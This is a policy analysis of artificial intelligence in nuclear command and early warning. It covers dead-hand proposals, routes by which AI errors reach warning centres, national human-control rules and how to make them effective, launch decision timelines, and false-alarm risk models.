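The strongest argument for using AI in nuclear command is still the volume of data, which would grow sharply if the Pentagon linked dozens to hundreds of satellites to track hypersonic weapons, as it has considered doing. Messmer thinks faster analysis could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate. AI also offers protection against human fatigue. Most of these benefits come from filtering and organising data, so a state could have them without letting AI declare that an attack has begun.

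In *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, Reiner and Wehsener (2019) identified 99 NC3 subsystems from public sources. After interviewing experts, they judged about 39 per cent of these to be plausible candidates for deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. They also give a larger figure of more than 93 candidates, which applies the same percentage to a high estimate of the total and so assumes that the subsystems they could not identify resemble the ones they could. None of the designers they spoke to had said they intended to make these changes. Many of the candidates are radios and signal processors, where a single error would be fairly harmless, but Reiner and Wehsener ask how errors would compound if many subsystems fed information upwards. For example, if 39 subsystems each worked correctly 99.9 per cent of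 the time and failed independently, the chance that at least one was wrong at a given moment would be almost 4 per cent.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two military educators, went much further in 2019. In Air University's *America Needs a Dead Hand*, they argued that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, and stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection. They considered building forces that could survive a surprise attack, striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and placing weapons close enough to Russia and China to push them into arms control. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. They admitted that AI's failures were "numerous" and that nobody can learn nuclear war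 by repetition, as a program learns Go. Lowther later wrote in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019) that the provocative title was meant to attract readers.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by the same two authors in War on the Rocks five years later, filled in the details. A newly elected president would go through attack scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the response chosen for the closest matching scenario. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response. The president might switch on automatic mode during a crisis and announce it to the adversary. For each function, several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before the data moved forward, and a person would step in if they did not.

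CSIS accepts that the diagnosis may be right but rejects the remedy. It cites a test in which Amazon's facial recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had used a confidence threshold of 80 per cent instead of the recommended 95, and CSIS asks what threshold would be acceptable for nuclear weapons. Agreement among algorithms does not prove they are right, because different designs can share the same training data and sensor feed, and all of them could have classified the test data of November 1979 as a real attack.

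Automatic mode would also operate at the worst time. The invented crisis year in the earlier calculation had 20 ambiguous events, and the better AI misreported 1 event in 1,000. With nobody to catch the error and no leader to hesitate, the expected number of mistaken launches would be:

20 × 0.001 = 0.02, or 1 in 50.

The existing system produced ten times as many false reports, but its risk in the same crisis was lower, at 1 in 100, because people still stood between the report and the launch. Using several algorithms could reduce the 1 in 50 risk, but only to the extent that their errors were independent.

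A short warning time does not require a fast response. An attacker has to expect retaliation, but the retaliation need not come within minutes, so the first of Lowther and McGiffin's own alternatives answers their problem better. Hruby and Miller also describe a proposal by the retired admiral James Winnefeld, under which a president would decide during an apparent attack what should happen if he were killed. Forces would act only after multiple confirmed nuclear explosions and a delay of some hours, so a false alarm could not start a war. Another article in War on the Rocks raises the further objection that a state could use an automated system to support aggression as well as to deter it.

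### Is exclusion realistic?

Rautenbach rated keeping AI out of nuclear command as unrealistic because the pressure to automate is too strong. He is probably right that AI can't be excluded completely. Reiner and Wehsener write that older kinds of AI have long been part of American and Russian NC3, and that the remaining questions are where more AI will be added, how much, and at what risk.

The same pressure has not overcome narrower limits. The United States built rockets that could broadcast launch orders, much like Perimeter's, but never combined them into a dead hand, for fear of accidents. It kept to that decision even though its main rival had made the opposite one. More recently, the plan for the B-21 bomber that Hruby and Miller describe allows it to fly without a crew only on non-nuclear missions. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from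 the Chinese military, none of which sought AI for nuclear decisions. This evidence is useful but limited, because public requests would not include secret projects and early-warning software might not count as a "nuclear decision".

Lin doubts that any state could verify another's limits on AI, because an inspector cannot tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is running. This weakens the case for treaties that keep AI out of nuclear tasks. The problem matters much less for a state that excludes AI to avoid being misled by its own software, because that protection works whatever its rival does.

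### How AI gets around an exclusion

A ban on AI inside NC3 does not stop AI-processed information from entering it. One likely source is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's AI-reliant network of sensors and commanders. General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in 2020 that "NC3 has to inform JADC2 and JADC2 has to inform NC3". NORAD has also reportedly worked on an AI system called Pathfinder, which combines data from military, commercial and government sensors to help with early warning.

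Suppose that a warning centre follows a rule excluding AI from its work, but an image classifier outside NC3 wrongly identifies trucks leaving a Russian base as missile launchers. An analyst tells the centre that launch preparations are under way, without mentioning the software. An hour later, a satellite detects a flash of heat in the same area. Officers who would normally have waited for radar now think they have two pieces of evidence, although one is a classification error.

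Hruby and Miller identify the risk that incorrect analysis will move up from conventional systems into NC3. Poorly checked intelligence has already had deadly results in conventional war. On 28 February 2026, during the war with Iran, a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people. Agahi discusses the strike as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the intelligence behind them.

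AI can also enter nuclear command through shared equipment. If engineers install a machine-learning filter at a satellite ground station for missile defence, the nuclear warning centre may receive the filtered data too. AI can raise nuclear risk even when it isn't part of a nuclear system. In one of Lin's scenarios, an AI has authority to attack satellites that guide the other side's conventional weapons. The other side also relies on those satellites for its nuclear forces, so it sees a strategic threat.

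### Physical separation and one-way links

Physical separation means running NC3 on computers and cables with no connection to other networks. It makes intrusion harder and prevents outside software from writing directly to a warning display. But Hruby and Miller caution that even systems their operators believe are disconnected, including Perimeter and the current American system, may have weaknesses that let an attacker in. Separation also cannot keep out conclusions that people bring with them, and warning officers need outside intelligence to interpret what they see.

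A one-way data link is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, for example a fibre with a light source at one end and a detector at the other. An outward link would let conventional commanders see nuclear warning data and would stop AI errors from coming back the same way, but it would provide only half of the exchange that Hyten wanted. An inward link would let intelligence in and make secrets harder to steal, but it would let through mistaken classifications as easily as correct ones. It would also prevent a warning officer from using the same link to request the original image.

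Separation is more useful close to the sensor. Splitting the raw signal before any AI processes it lets one copy go to the conventional users and their software while the other goes straight to the warning centre. This requires extra equipment and bandwidth, but costs much less than a second set of satellites. Intelligence reports need a different safeguard, such as a label showing which conclusions came from software.

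### Signs that an exclusion is eroding

The most direct check is a drill in which a warning crew works without any AI-processed input. If the crew can no longer reach an assessment, or needs much longer than it did a year earlier, it has come to depend on the AI, regardless of the rules. Auditors could also sample the intelligence reports used in past assessments and try to trace each claim to a sensor reading or a human source. A growing share of untraceable claims would suggest that AI conclusions were entering the reports without being labeled.

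Two other signs that a command is relying on software for the assessment are that it cuts the analysts who read raw data and that it expects reports sooner than a person could read the data.

Outsiders have less information, but contracts and testimony can reveal a change. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that missile detection should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to benefit from machine speed. Contract terms that permit automated workflows in warning software also suggest a move in that direction, even if nobody has yet switched the workflows on.

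In a crisis, commanders will want every tool available, including ones they had excluded for good reasons, and crews may keep using those tools afterward out of habit. An emergency waiver with a fixed expiry date would at least force officials to decide again whether to allow them once the pressure had eased.

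## Writing a human-control rule that changes what people do

When a government uses AI in nuclear warning or planning, its usual safeguard is a promise that people will stay in control. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) have all made such a promise, and India and Pakistan have made similar ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Some of these promises cover only the use of nuclear weapons. Others also cover informing the leader who decides whether to use them, and only these address false warnings.

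### What the national texts cover

The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review has the broadest American wording, committing to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The sentence appears in a paragraph on unintended escalation, as ChinaTalk points out, so its drafters probably had accidents and false alarms in mind. Britain, France and the United States had used very similar words in a joint paper two months earlier, and France referred to that paper in its 2026 report to the NPT review conference.

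Britain's own defence AI strategy of June 2022 is narrower. It promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems. Political control would still be maintained if a prime minister ordered a launch because of an AI error.

Congress also chose narrower wording. Section 1638 of the FY2025 NDAA, the annual defence authorisation act, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section lists the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from commanders, and "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", but not informing the president. In the same section, Congress welcomed AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a statement by a campaign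 group that helped develop the section, likewise interprets it as allowing AI in early warning. The section contains no penalty and no duty to report.

An earlier bill had more force but an equally narrow scope. The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, sponsored by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would have barred federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system that lacked "meaningful human control". The bill defined an autonomous weapons system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Warning software does not engage targets, so the ban would not have covered it. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2024) describes the bill as requiring human oversight of every process that informs or executes a launch, but that description fits the posture review the bill cites better than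 the ban itself. The bill lapsed in January 2025.

| Text | Status | Launching | Informing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Government policy | Yes, as "political control" | No |
| US–British–French paper, August 2022 | Joint commitment | Yes | Yes, for "critical" actions |
| US posture review, October 2022 | Government policy | Yes | Yes, for "critical" actions |
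| Markey–Lieu bill, 2023 | Lapsed | Yes, through a ban on funds | No |
| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Law, as a statement of policy | Yes, for carrying out the president's decision | No |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Government policy | Yes | Yes |
| Senate committee text, fiscal 2027 | Draft | Yes, for the decision to launch | Not in the nuclear ban |

The American policy has survived a change of president with slightly different wording. In May 2026, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions", dropping the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The older text applied to each critical action separately. The newer text could mean the same, but an official could also claim to meet it with one person somewhere in the process. A fuller statement may not come soon, because the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge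 Colby, told senators in March that he did not plan a formal posture review (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*). His department is instead conducting a less formal "nuclear strategy review", according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026).

Congress has added little so far. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) lists five notable AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act, none of which sets a rule for nuclear launch. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A separate proposal, the AI Guardrails Act, has a similar ban (Senator Slotkin's office, *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager*, 2026). The committee left out a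 ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed eight days earlier.

The House committee's version is less detailed but covers an earlier stage than the Senate's. It would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Neither bill had become law by mid-November. The House had passed its version 216 to 212, the Senate's had stalled, and staff were negotiating a compromise, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027.

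Other nuclear-armed states use even looser wording. Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs, but it opposes writing "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define the term. In 2025, a year after its joint statement with the United States, China published a white paper that calls for human control of weapons "to prevent unauthorized actions", which is a different problem from an authorised launch based on a false warning. India's foreign secretary promised in February 2026 that decisions on nuclear weapons would remain under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle.

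A human-control rule that covers only the launch decision would not be enough for a nuclear-armed drone. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, point out that sending a drone on patrol, unlike firing a missile, is not a decision to strike. Someone could make the launch decision properly and still lose control of the drone, as American operators lost an RQ-170 stealth drone to Iran in 2011. When they wrote, the United States had no official policy of keeping a crew aboard the B-21 bomber on nuclear missions, and they recommended adopting one.

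### Why a person in the loop may not be enough

Critics of the phrase argue that a person can be present at every step and still have no effect on the result. They do not usually want to remove the person. Their argument has several premises, and much of the evidence for them comes from conventional weapons that work at a very different pace.

Lack of time is the premise that transfers least reliably to nuclear command. Air-defence crews facing a mass attack cannot judge each incoming missile, and Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, expects the same difficulty in cyber operations. In the war with Iran, both sides searched for moving targets, fired and checked the results in cycles that one military analysis called a "90-second war". AI Frontiers argues that nuclear weapons are meant for large targets, usually chosen in advance, so no such cycle rushes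 the decision. According to Shanahan, leaders may have days or weeks to deliberate in some scenarios but only minutes under launch on warning. The premise therefore holds for launch on warning, but leaders can change that policy, whereas air-defence crews cannot give themselves more time.

The AI's opacity is a problem however fast decisions must be made. Guerra points out that tools for interpreting models need extra computing and time. Checking the input data by hand also takes time, and the delay can cancel the speed advantage that justified using AI. This applies to nuclear warning as well as conventional targeting. But a crew that can check the sensors itself, as officers did in 1979 and 1980, does not need to know why the software reported a missile.

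The critics' remaining premise is that people habitually defer to automated systems. In 2003, highly automated US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. Depp and Scharre stress that people were in the loop both times but did not fully understand the system and were not effectively in control. Kania adds the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew took it for a fighter. She blames too much trust in the ship's Aegis system but also its complicated displays, so this case is less clear evidence of deference.

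These crews were making fast tactical decisions, and a president is in a different position. AI Frontiers argues that political leaders trust their own judgement too much to follow a machine's advice against it. That may be right about leaders, but it is less reassuring about the officers who assess the warning. A sceptical president who hears a confident general describe an attack may not know that the general is repeating a duty officer who accepted what the software reported. The premise that people defer to machines is therefore strongest at the warning centre, which the narrower texts do not cover.

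A human-control rule could still fail with an alert, unhurried and independent-minded leader if the information is unreliable. NTI (2025), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, began a study with 32 expert interviews after its advisers raised the concern that a human in the loop might be necessary but insufficient, because AI and other new technologies could corrupt the information that person receives. This is a particular problem for a launch decision, because a president can see the missiles only through the warning system, while a patrol commander can sometimes go and look.

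### Why the rule is still worth having

The rule is still useful because it prohibits the worst arrangement, in which software detects an attack and fires with nobody able to stop it. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) wants the Pentagon to use AI to understand how conflicts escalate, but he concludes that the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. His support suggests that the minimum rule appeals to people who want more military AI as well as to those who want less.

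Even a poor human check has some value. In the invented crisis year used earlier, an AI with nobody to catch its errors produced an expected 0.02 mistaken launches, or 1 in 50. Suppose that a crew approves nine out of ten of its false reports, and that leaders act on half of those that reach them:

20 × 0.001 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.009, or about 1 in 110.

The risk falls by more than half, even though the crew approves almost everything put to it. Most of the reduction comes from the leaders' hesitation, which an automatic system would remove.

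A state that adopts the rule gives up only automatic retaliation, which it hardly needs if its forces can survive a first strike. The rule adds no delay to the existing American procedure, because the president already makes the decision. Putting the rule into law makes it harder to abandon, since, as Depp and Scharre note, a later administration could reverse a Pentagon policy but would need Congress to change a statute. They cite a precedent from the 1980s, when Congress required an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority" for strategic missile defences.

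Guerra's verdict on such legislation, "essential but insufficient", seems right. The danger is that officials treat the minimum as the whole safeguard.

### From a phrase to requirements

According to Depp and Scharre, the posture review leaves unclear whether "critical" actions are only those immediately around the president or also those further down the chain of command. It also leaves unclear whether an officer may simply pass on an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or must understand the data and reach his own judgement. A 2026 follow-up in War on the Rocks found that much work remained on the American commitment.

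Directive 3000.09's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would not settle these questions. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote, explains that the phrase does not require manual control. A person may assess the situation and deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. Applied to nuclear weapons, that standard might even permit Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode, since a president would have exercised judgement when switching it on. A nuclear rule should therefore require a person to judge each warning after it arrives.

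The Senate committee's draft shows how a legislature can be more specific. It would require ways to intervene or terminate, adequate monitoring data for controllers, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a repository for failures and near misses. The committee wrote these duties for autonomous weapons and military AI in general, so they would need adapting to a warning centre. One possible set of requirements is below.

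| Requirement | What an inspector would check | How a unit could comply on paper only |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum time for review | The interval between alert and decision in drills | An officer decides at once and waits for the clock |
| Access to the raw data | Whether officers open the sensor images and can interpret them | The images are on another system that nobody has time to open |
| Power to reject without penalty | The steps needed to reject and to approve, and the later careers of officers who rejected | Rejection needs a superior's permission and approval does not |
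| A record of disagreement | Whether a dissenting view reached the leaders' conference call | Officers write down their doubts after the event |
| A named person responsible | The roster for each shift and the powers of each post | The named person cannot stop or change the report |

The minimum review time needs careful design, because a rule that held back a real warning for several minutes would be dangerous. The rule could require the centre to send every alert to leaders at once, labelled "unreviewed", and forbid it from calling the alert an assessment until the review ended. If the time ran out with no decision, the label would stay, and silence would not count as approval. Military advisers could also be ordered not to recommend a launch based on an unreviewed alert, though that order could not bind the president. Planners could set the minimum by timing crews in exercises as they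 looked for planted errors. If careful review took longer than the time the AI had saved, the AI would not have given leaders more time to decide.

Access to the data depends partly on the words on the screen. Depp and Scharre describe software that recognises a missile being fuelled. If the display reads "fueling", it shows what the software detected, and an analyst might look for more information. The label "preparing to launch" adds a conclusion about the adversary's plans. An inspector could review the possible alerts and remove every word that the sensor data cannot support.

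The right to reject and the record of disagreement work best together. The log should show what the software reported, which images the officer opened, what the officer decided, and why. An officer's doubts should be sent in the same message as the machine's report, so that nobody receives one without the other. Investigators should review mistaken approvals as strictly as mistaken rejections, or officers will learn that agreeing with the machine is safer for them.

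Making a named officer responsible can backfire if the officer has no power to go with the blame. The officer needs the authority to withhold the word "assessment" from a report, and someone more senior should be answerable for approving the software. Otherwise, an officer who had 30 seconds and a one-line display could be blamed for a decision a procurement office made years earlier.

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) recommends that states separate early-warning systems from the systems that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to physically carry the results from one to the other. This would stop software from passing an error directly between them. But a tired officer can retype a false alarm as easily as forward it, so the other requirements are still needed.

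Secrecy makes enforcement harder but not impossible. Under the fiscal 2026 act, the Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, and must give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. Congress could require the same for any waiver of a nuclear human-control rule. Testing may be a weaker point, because the Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose funding the department's latest budget request would cut by two-thirds.

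### The same warning under two rules

Suppose that during a crisis, sunlight on high cloud produces five bright spots in an infrared image at a warning centre, and the software classifies them as missiles with 97 per cent confidence. Leaders have about ten minutes before they would have to act.

In the first version, the officer's screen shows "ATTACK: 5 MISSILES, 97%" and two buttons. Approval takes one click. Rejection requires a written reason and a call to the commander, who will ask why a captain is contradicting a system that has been right all year. The sensor images are on a terminal across the room. The officer approves after 20 seconds, and on the conference call a general tells the president that the warning centre has assessed an attack. The president, who has no reason to doubt the centre, has nine minutes left and chooses a plan. Because people approved the warning, made the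 decision and transmitted the order, a lawyer could argue that the government had complied with every text in the first table.

In the second version, the software makes the same error with the same confidence. Leaders receive an alert at once, but it reads "five heat sources, unreviewed". The named officer has three minutes to review the images, which are on the same screen. The spots lie along the edge of a cloud and are not moving as rising missiles would. The officer rejects the classification, but a colleague thinks two of the spots might be missiles. Both opinions go to the conference call. After four minutes, the president hears that the software has reported five missiles, that the responsible officer thinks it is wrong and that one colleague is unsure. The president still has six minutes to decide, and a reason to wait.

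The second rule does not guarantee the right answer. The officer could misread the images, the false signal could look exactly like a missile plume, or the president could ignore the doubts. If the attack were real, leaders would receive the alert at the same moment as under the first rule but wait longer for a firm assessment.

### Signs that the rule has failed

If a crew almost never overrules the system, that on its own is weak evidence that the human-control rule has failed, because a crew working with accurate software should agree with it most of the time. Real operations would also provide almost no cases to count, since false reports of an attack are so rare. Inspectors would have to plant false alarms in exercises and mix them with simulated real attacks, because a crew that rejected every report would score perfectly on false alarms alone.

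Such a test can be fairly small. In the earlier example, a more accurate AI made the whole system more dangerous once people missed more than 1 in 10 of its false alarms. If a group of crews caught 29 independent planted false alarms in a row, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that the group's miss rate in those exercises was below 1 in 10. This is far fewer than the 30,000 trials needed to show that software has a very low failure rate. The test would still understate the real miss rate if the crews knew they were in an exercise or if the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

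The logs can show earlier that a rule isn't changing what officers do. Officers may decide within seconds of every alert, leave the raw images unopened for months, or enter the same reasons shift after shift. A unit that has recorded no disagreement in a year might have excellent software, but its officers might also have learned not to object. Changes to the rule can also be a warning sign. If commanders shorten the review time after each exercise because crews "always agree anyway", they are treating deference as evidence that review is unnecessary.

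## Giving leaders more time before a launch decision

A three-minute review of a missile alert is useful only if the president can wait for it. Under launch on warning, the time an officer spends checking the raw images leaves less time for the decision. A government can ease this pressure by speeding up the other steps, or by changing its plans so that nobody has to decide before the warheads would land. Waiting until then protects against even a very convincing AI error, because no explosions follow a false alarm.

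### The time budget for a land-based attack

Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, sets out the American procedure minute by minute, starting when Russia launches a land-based missile.

| Minutes after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Satellites detect the missile's plume and alert the warning centres |
| 1–4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
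| 4–9 | Officers notify the president and connect advisers to the call |
| 9–10 | STRATCOM's commander explains the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates, while radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15 |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves his identity, and the Pentagon transmits it |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order and unlock their missiles |
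| 22–27 | The missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

Ten minutes pass before the president has heard the options, and sending the order and firing the missiles takes another ten. That leaves the president seven minutes to decide. Radar confirmation may not come until minute 15, so waiting for it could leave only two.

Other estimates vary widely. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, gives the president two or three minutes at best, but in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, a report for NTI, he and Brown allow "at most twelve minutes". Different assumptions about how long a launch takes probably explain part of the gap. Brown and Lewis count two minutes for silo missiles, whereas Blair counts ten from the president's order until the last missile has left. A 1975 RAND report posted by the National Security Archive falls in between, with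 about seven minutes from the decision until the missiles reach high altitude.

All these figures assume that the procedure works. The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes a "decision conference" in which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would help ensure that the president was "fully informed". According to Blair, the chairman and other senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, in both exercises and real situations. Those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

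### A closer submarine launch

A missile launched from a submarine near the coast arrives in about 15 minutes, which is too little time for the same steps. Warning and briefing take ten minutes, and ordering and launching take another ten, so the steps would run five minutes over even if the president spent no time deliberating. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement*, the annex to a risk model, use older estimates that allow more time for land-based attacks but reach much the same result for submarines.

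| Attack on | Launched from | Most likely decision time if two types of sensor must agree | If one type is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Land | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| United States | Submarine | 0 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Russia | Land | 11 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Russia | Submarine | 0 minutes | 0 minutes |

Russia has less time partly because of geography. Podvig (2006) calculated in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* that American submarines could hit Moscow within 15 minutes, while Russian submarines at the time patrolled so far from the American coast that their missiles would take about 25. Russian radars are also close to the targets they protect, so they detect missiles late. In some scenarios, a second type of sensor would confirm an attack on Russia only ten minutes before impact.

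### Whether faster AI would add minutes

Suppose AI let American warning crews report at minute 2 instead of minute 4, and every later step up to the briefing also came two minutes earlier. The president would have nine minutes instead of seven. But the radars could not confirm the attack any sooner, because they cannot detect the missiles until they come into view. The two extra minutes would come before radar confirmation, when only the satellites had reported, and the time between confirmation and the deadline would stay the same.

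Extra minutes help if people can use them to resolve a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time this takes follows an exponential distribution, and their most likely value for its average is 3.5 minutes. With that average, the share of false alarms still unresolved after *w* minutes is e^(−*w*/3.5).

| Minutes available for checking | False alarms still unresolved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 56% |
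| 7 | 14% |
| 9 | 8% |
| 12 | 3% |

By this formula, two more minutes would resolve almost half of the false alarms still open at minute 7. The formula describes routine alarms like those American crews handled around 1980, when they could check their instruments. If an AI has put the same false picture on every screen, more time with those screens would not help.

The president might also not get the extra minutes. Commanders could use them to prepare more options, or a rival could cancel them out by moving submarines closer. The most tempting use would be to call the president when only one sensor has signaled an attack. In the estimates above, this adds about five minutes for a land-based attack but gives up independent confirmation.

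History suggests that militaries use better warning to act faster. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), the Soviet Union had no system for putting missiles on alert for prompt launch until the early 1970s. Once both superpowers could detect incoming missiles, both developed the option of launching their own before those missiles landed. Former US officials told ChinaTalk that they expected AI to help early warning. But the interview also raised the question of whether better data would just make escalation "faster and more opaque", and no public evidence settles it.

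Better warning systems can also make people trust them too much. Podvig thought the decay of Russia's warning network after 1991 had probably helped in one way, because its operators had learned to doubt it. The American system made serious errors less often, but he thought misplaced trust might make a mistaken launch more likely there overall. He therefore opposed helping Russia upgrade its network, and adding AI would be an upgrade of this kind.

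### What the Barrett model estimates

Barrett and colleagues published the model behind these decision times in *Science & Global Security*. It estimates how often the United States or Russia would launch because of a false alarm. The model is a fault tree, a diagram that traces a mistaken launch back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

In the American procedure, a signal from one sensor leads to a "missile display conference". If a second sensor agrees, officers call a "threat assessment conference", and if their confidence is high, they bring in the president through a "missile attack conference". Between 1977 and 1983, the United States held 43 to 255 missile display conferences and either zero or two threat assessment conferences each year. The modellers knew of no false alarm that had reached the third stage in the United States. They counted one in Russia, in 1995, when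 a Norwegian scientific rocket looked like a possible American submarine missile and the leadership decided not to respond.

The model treats false alarms as random events with a constant average rate. For each route to a launch, it multiplies the rate of alarms by the probability of every further condition, such as a crisis or a decision to fire, and then adds up the routes:

annual rate = Σ (rate of one type of alarm × probability of each condition it needs)

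Since most of these inputs are uncertain, the modellers gave each a range and ran 10,000 combinations. They assumed a 0 to 6 per cent chance of a US–Russian crisis each year, most likely 2 per cent, with each crisis lasting 13 to 30 days. The results below are from the June 2013 preprint, which differs significantly from the final article.

| Annual probability of a mistaken launch | Average | Median | 90 per cent range |
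|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders might launch in calm periods or crises | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.0002 to 0.07 |
| Leaders would launch only in a crisis | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

On average, about half of the risk comes from crises and the rest from calm periods. But under the model's assumptions, crises take up an average of only about 14 hours a year, so an hour of crisis is several hundred times as dangerous as an hour of calm. One reason is that warning officers need less evidence in a crisis. NORAD in effect gave satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equal weight, and any two of them were enough for high confidence. If intelligence already pointed to an attack, one faulty sensor could therefore be enough. An AI that overestimated a rival's hostility could do harm this way even if it had no connection to the missile sensors.

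The absolute numbers deserve little weight. The modellers had only one case, the 1995 rocket, from which to estimate the chance that leaders would launch in a calm period. Their formula turns that one decision not to launch into an average launch probability of one in three. For crises they had no cases and treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They also applied American alarm rates from around 1980 to both countries, because NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s. The absence of a mistaken launch between 1975 and 2012 rules out only annual probabilities above about 8 per cent.

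The model is more useful for comparing postures, because many of its errors affect both sides of a comparison. But it may still underestimate or overestimate the value of measures that work mainly in crises, depending on how often crises actually happen.

### Ending launch on warning

To end launch on warning, a president would order planners to remove from the war plans any option to fire on sensor evidence alone. US Strategic Command would stop practising such launches, and crews would train to retaliate after an attack. Rautenbach recommended this change, along with taking silo missiles off high alert, to give leaders time to assess information from an AI. In 2015, a commission led by General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called for an urgent agreement between the United States and Russia to end launch on warning, according to Global Zero's *Hair-Trigger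 Alert*.

A president could make the change alone and even in secret, but could undo it just as easily. Podvig warns that a policy decision leaves the technical ability in place, and that leaders could reverse it in real time if the system reported a large attack. The 1994 "de-targeting" agreement, under which the United States and Russia removed target data from their missiles, has the same weakness. A president frightened by a false AI warning could therefore still abandon the policy within minutes. Even a president who kept to the policy could respond to the warning by sending bombers into the air, which the other side might take as preparation for an attack.

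Part of the pressure to launch early comes from the fear that the president will die before giving the order, because it would be very hard to get an executable decision from a successor (Carnegie Endowment, 2019). A delayed order would reduce that pressure. In *Prove It Before You Use It*, Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023) develop Admiral Winnefeld's proposal for such an order, known as "decide under attack". The president could cancel the order if the warning proved false, and could include submarines and silo missiles but keep the bombers on the ground to limit escalation.

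This plan is weak because a mistaken order must be cancelled to prevent a launch. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might fake an attack across several systems, provoke the order and then cut communications, but they expect the delay and backup channels to prevent a mistaken launch. It would be safer to make the order conditional on nuclear explosions, as in the version of Winnefeld's proposal described earlier. Without explosions, the order would then lapse even if nobody cancelled it. Falcone and colleagues would also accept agreement among additional sensors as evidence of an attack, but this gives much weaker protection if one AI processes all the sensor data.

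Russia's Perimeter system is a precedent for requiring evidence of nuclear explosions before a launch. In a lecture published by Princeton University (2023), the physicist Frank von Hippel called it "less of a hair trigger" than the American posture because it requires detected nuclear explosions in Russia. Such a rule does not make automation safe, but it can add a lot of protection.

### De-alerting silo missiles

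De-alerting goes further because a president cannot reverse it with a telephone call. Technicians could, for example, remove the warheads and store them away from the missiles. Plans that keep some warheads in reserve usually assume that putting them back on the missiles would take several days to several months. The Cartwright commission wanted the United States and Russia to de-alert in phases, starting with a fifth of their nuclear forces within a year.

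The delay matters because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled, redirected or destroyed after launch. If a false AI warning reached a president whose silo missiles had no warheads, the president could not use those missiles in a mistaken nuclear strike. But Brown and Lewis put the launch process for American submarine missiles at only twelve minutes, so the president could still order a strike from submarines. The warning could also start a rush to reattach warheads, which would leave both sides more dangerous than before the false warning.

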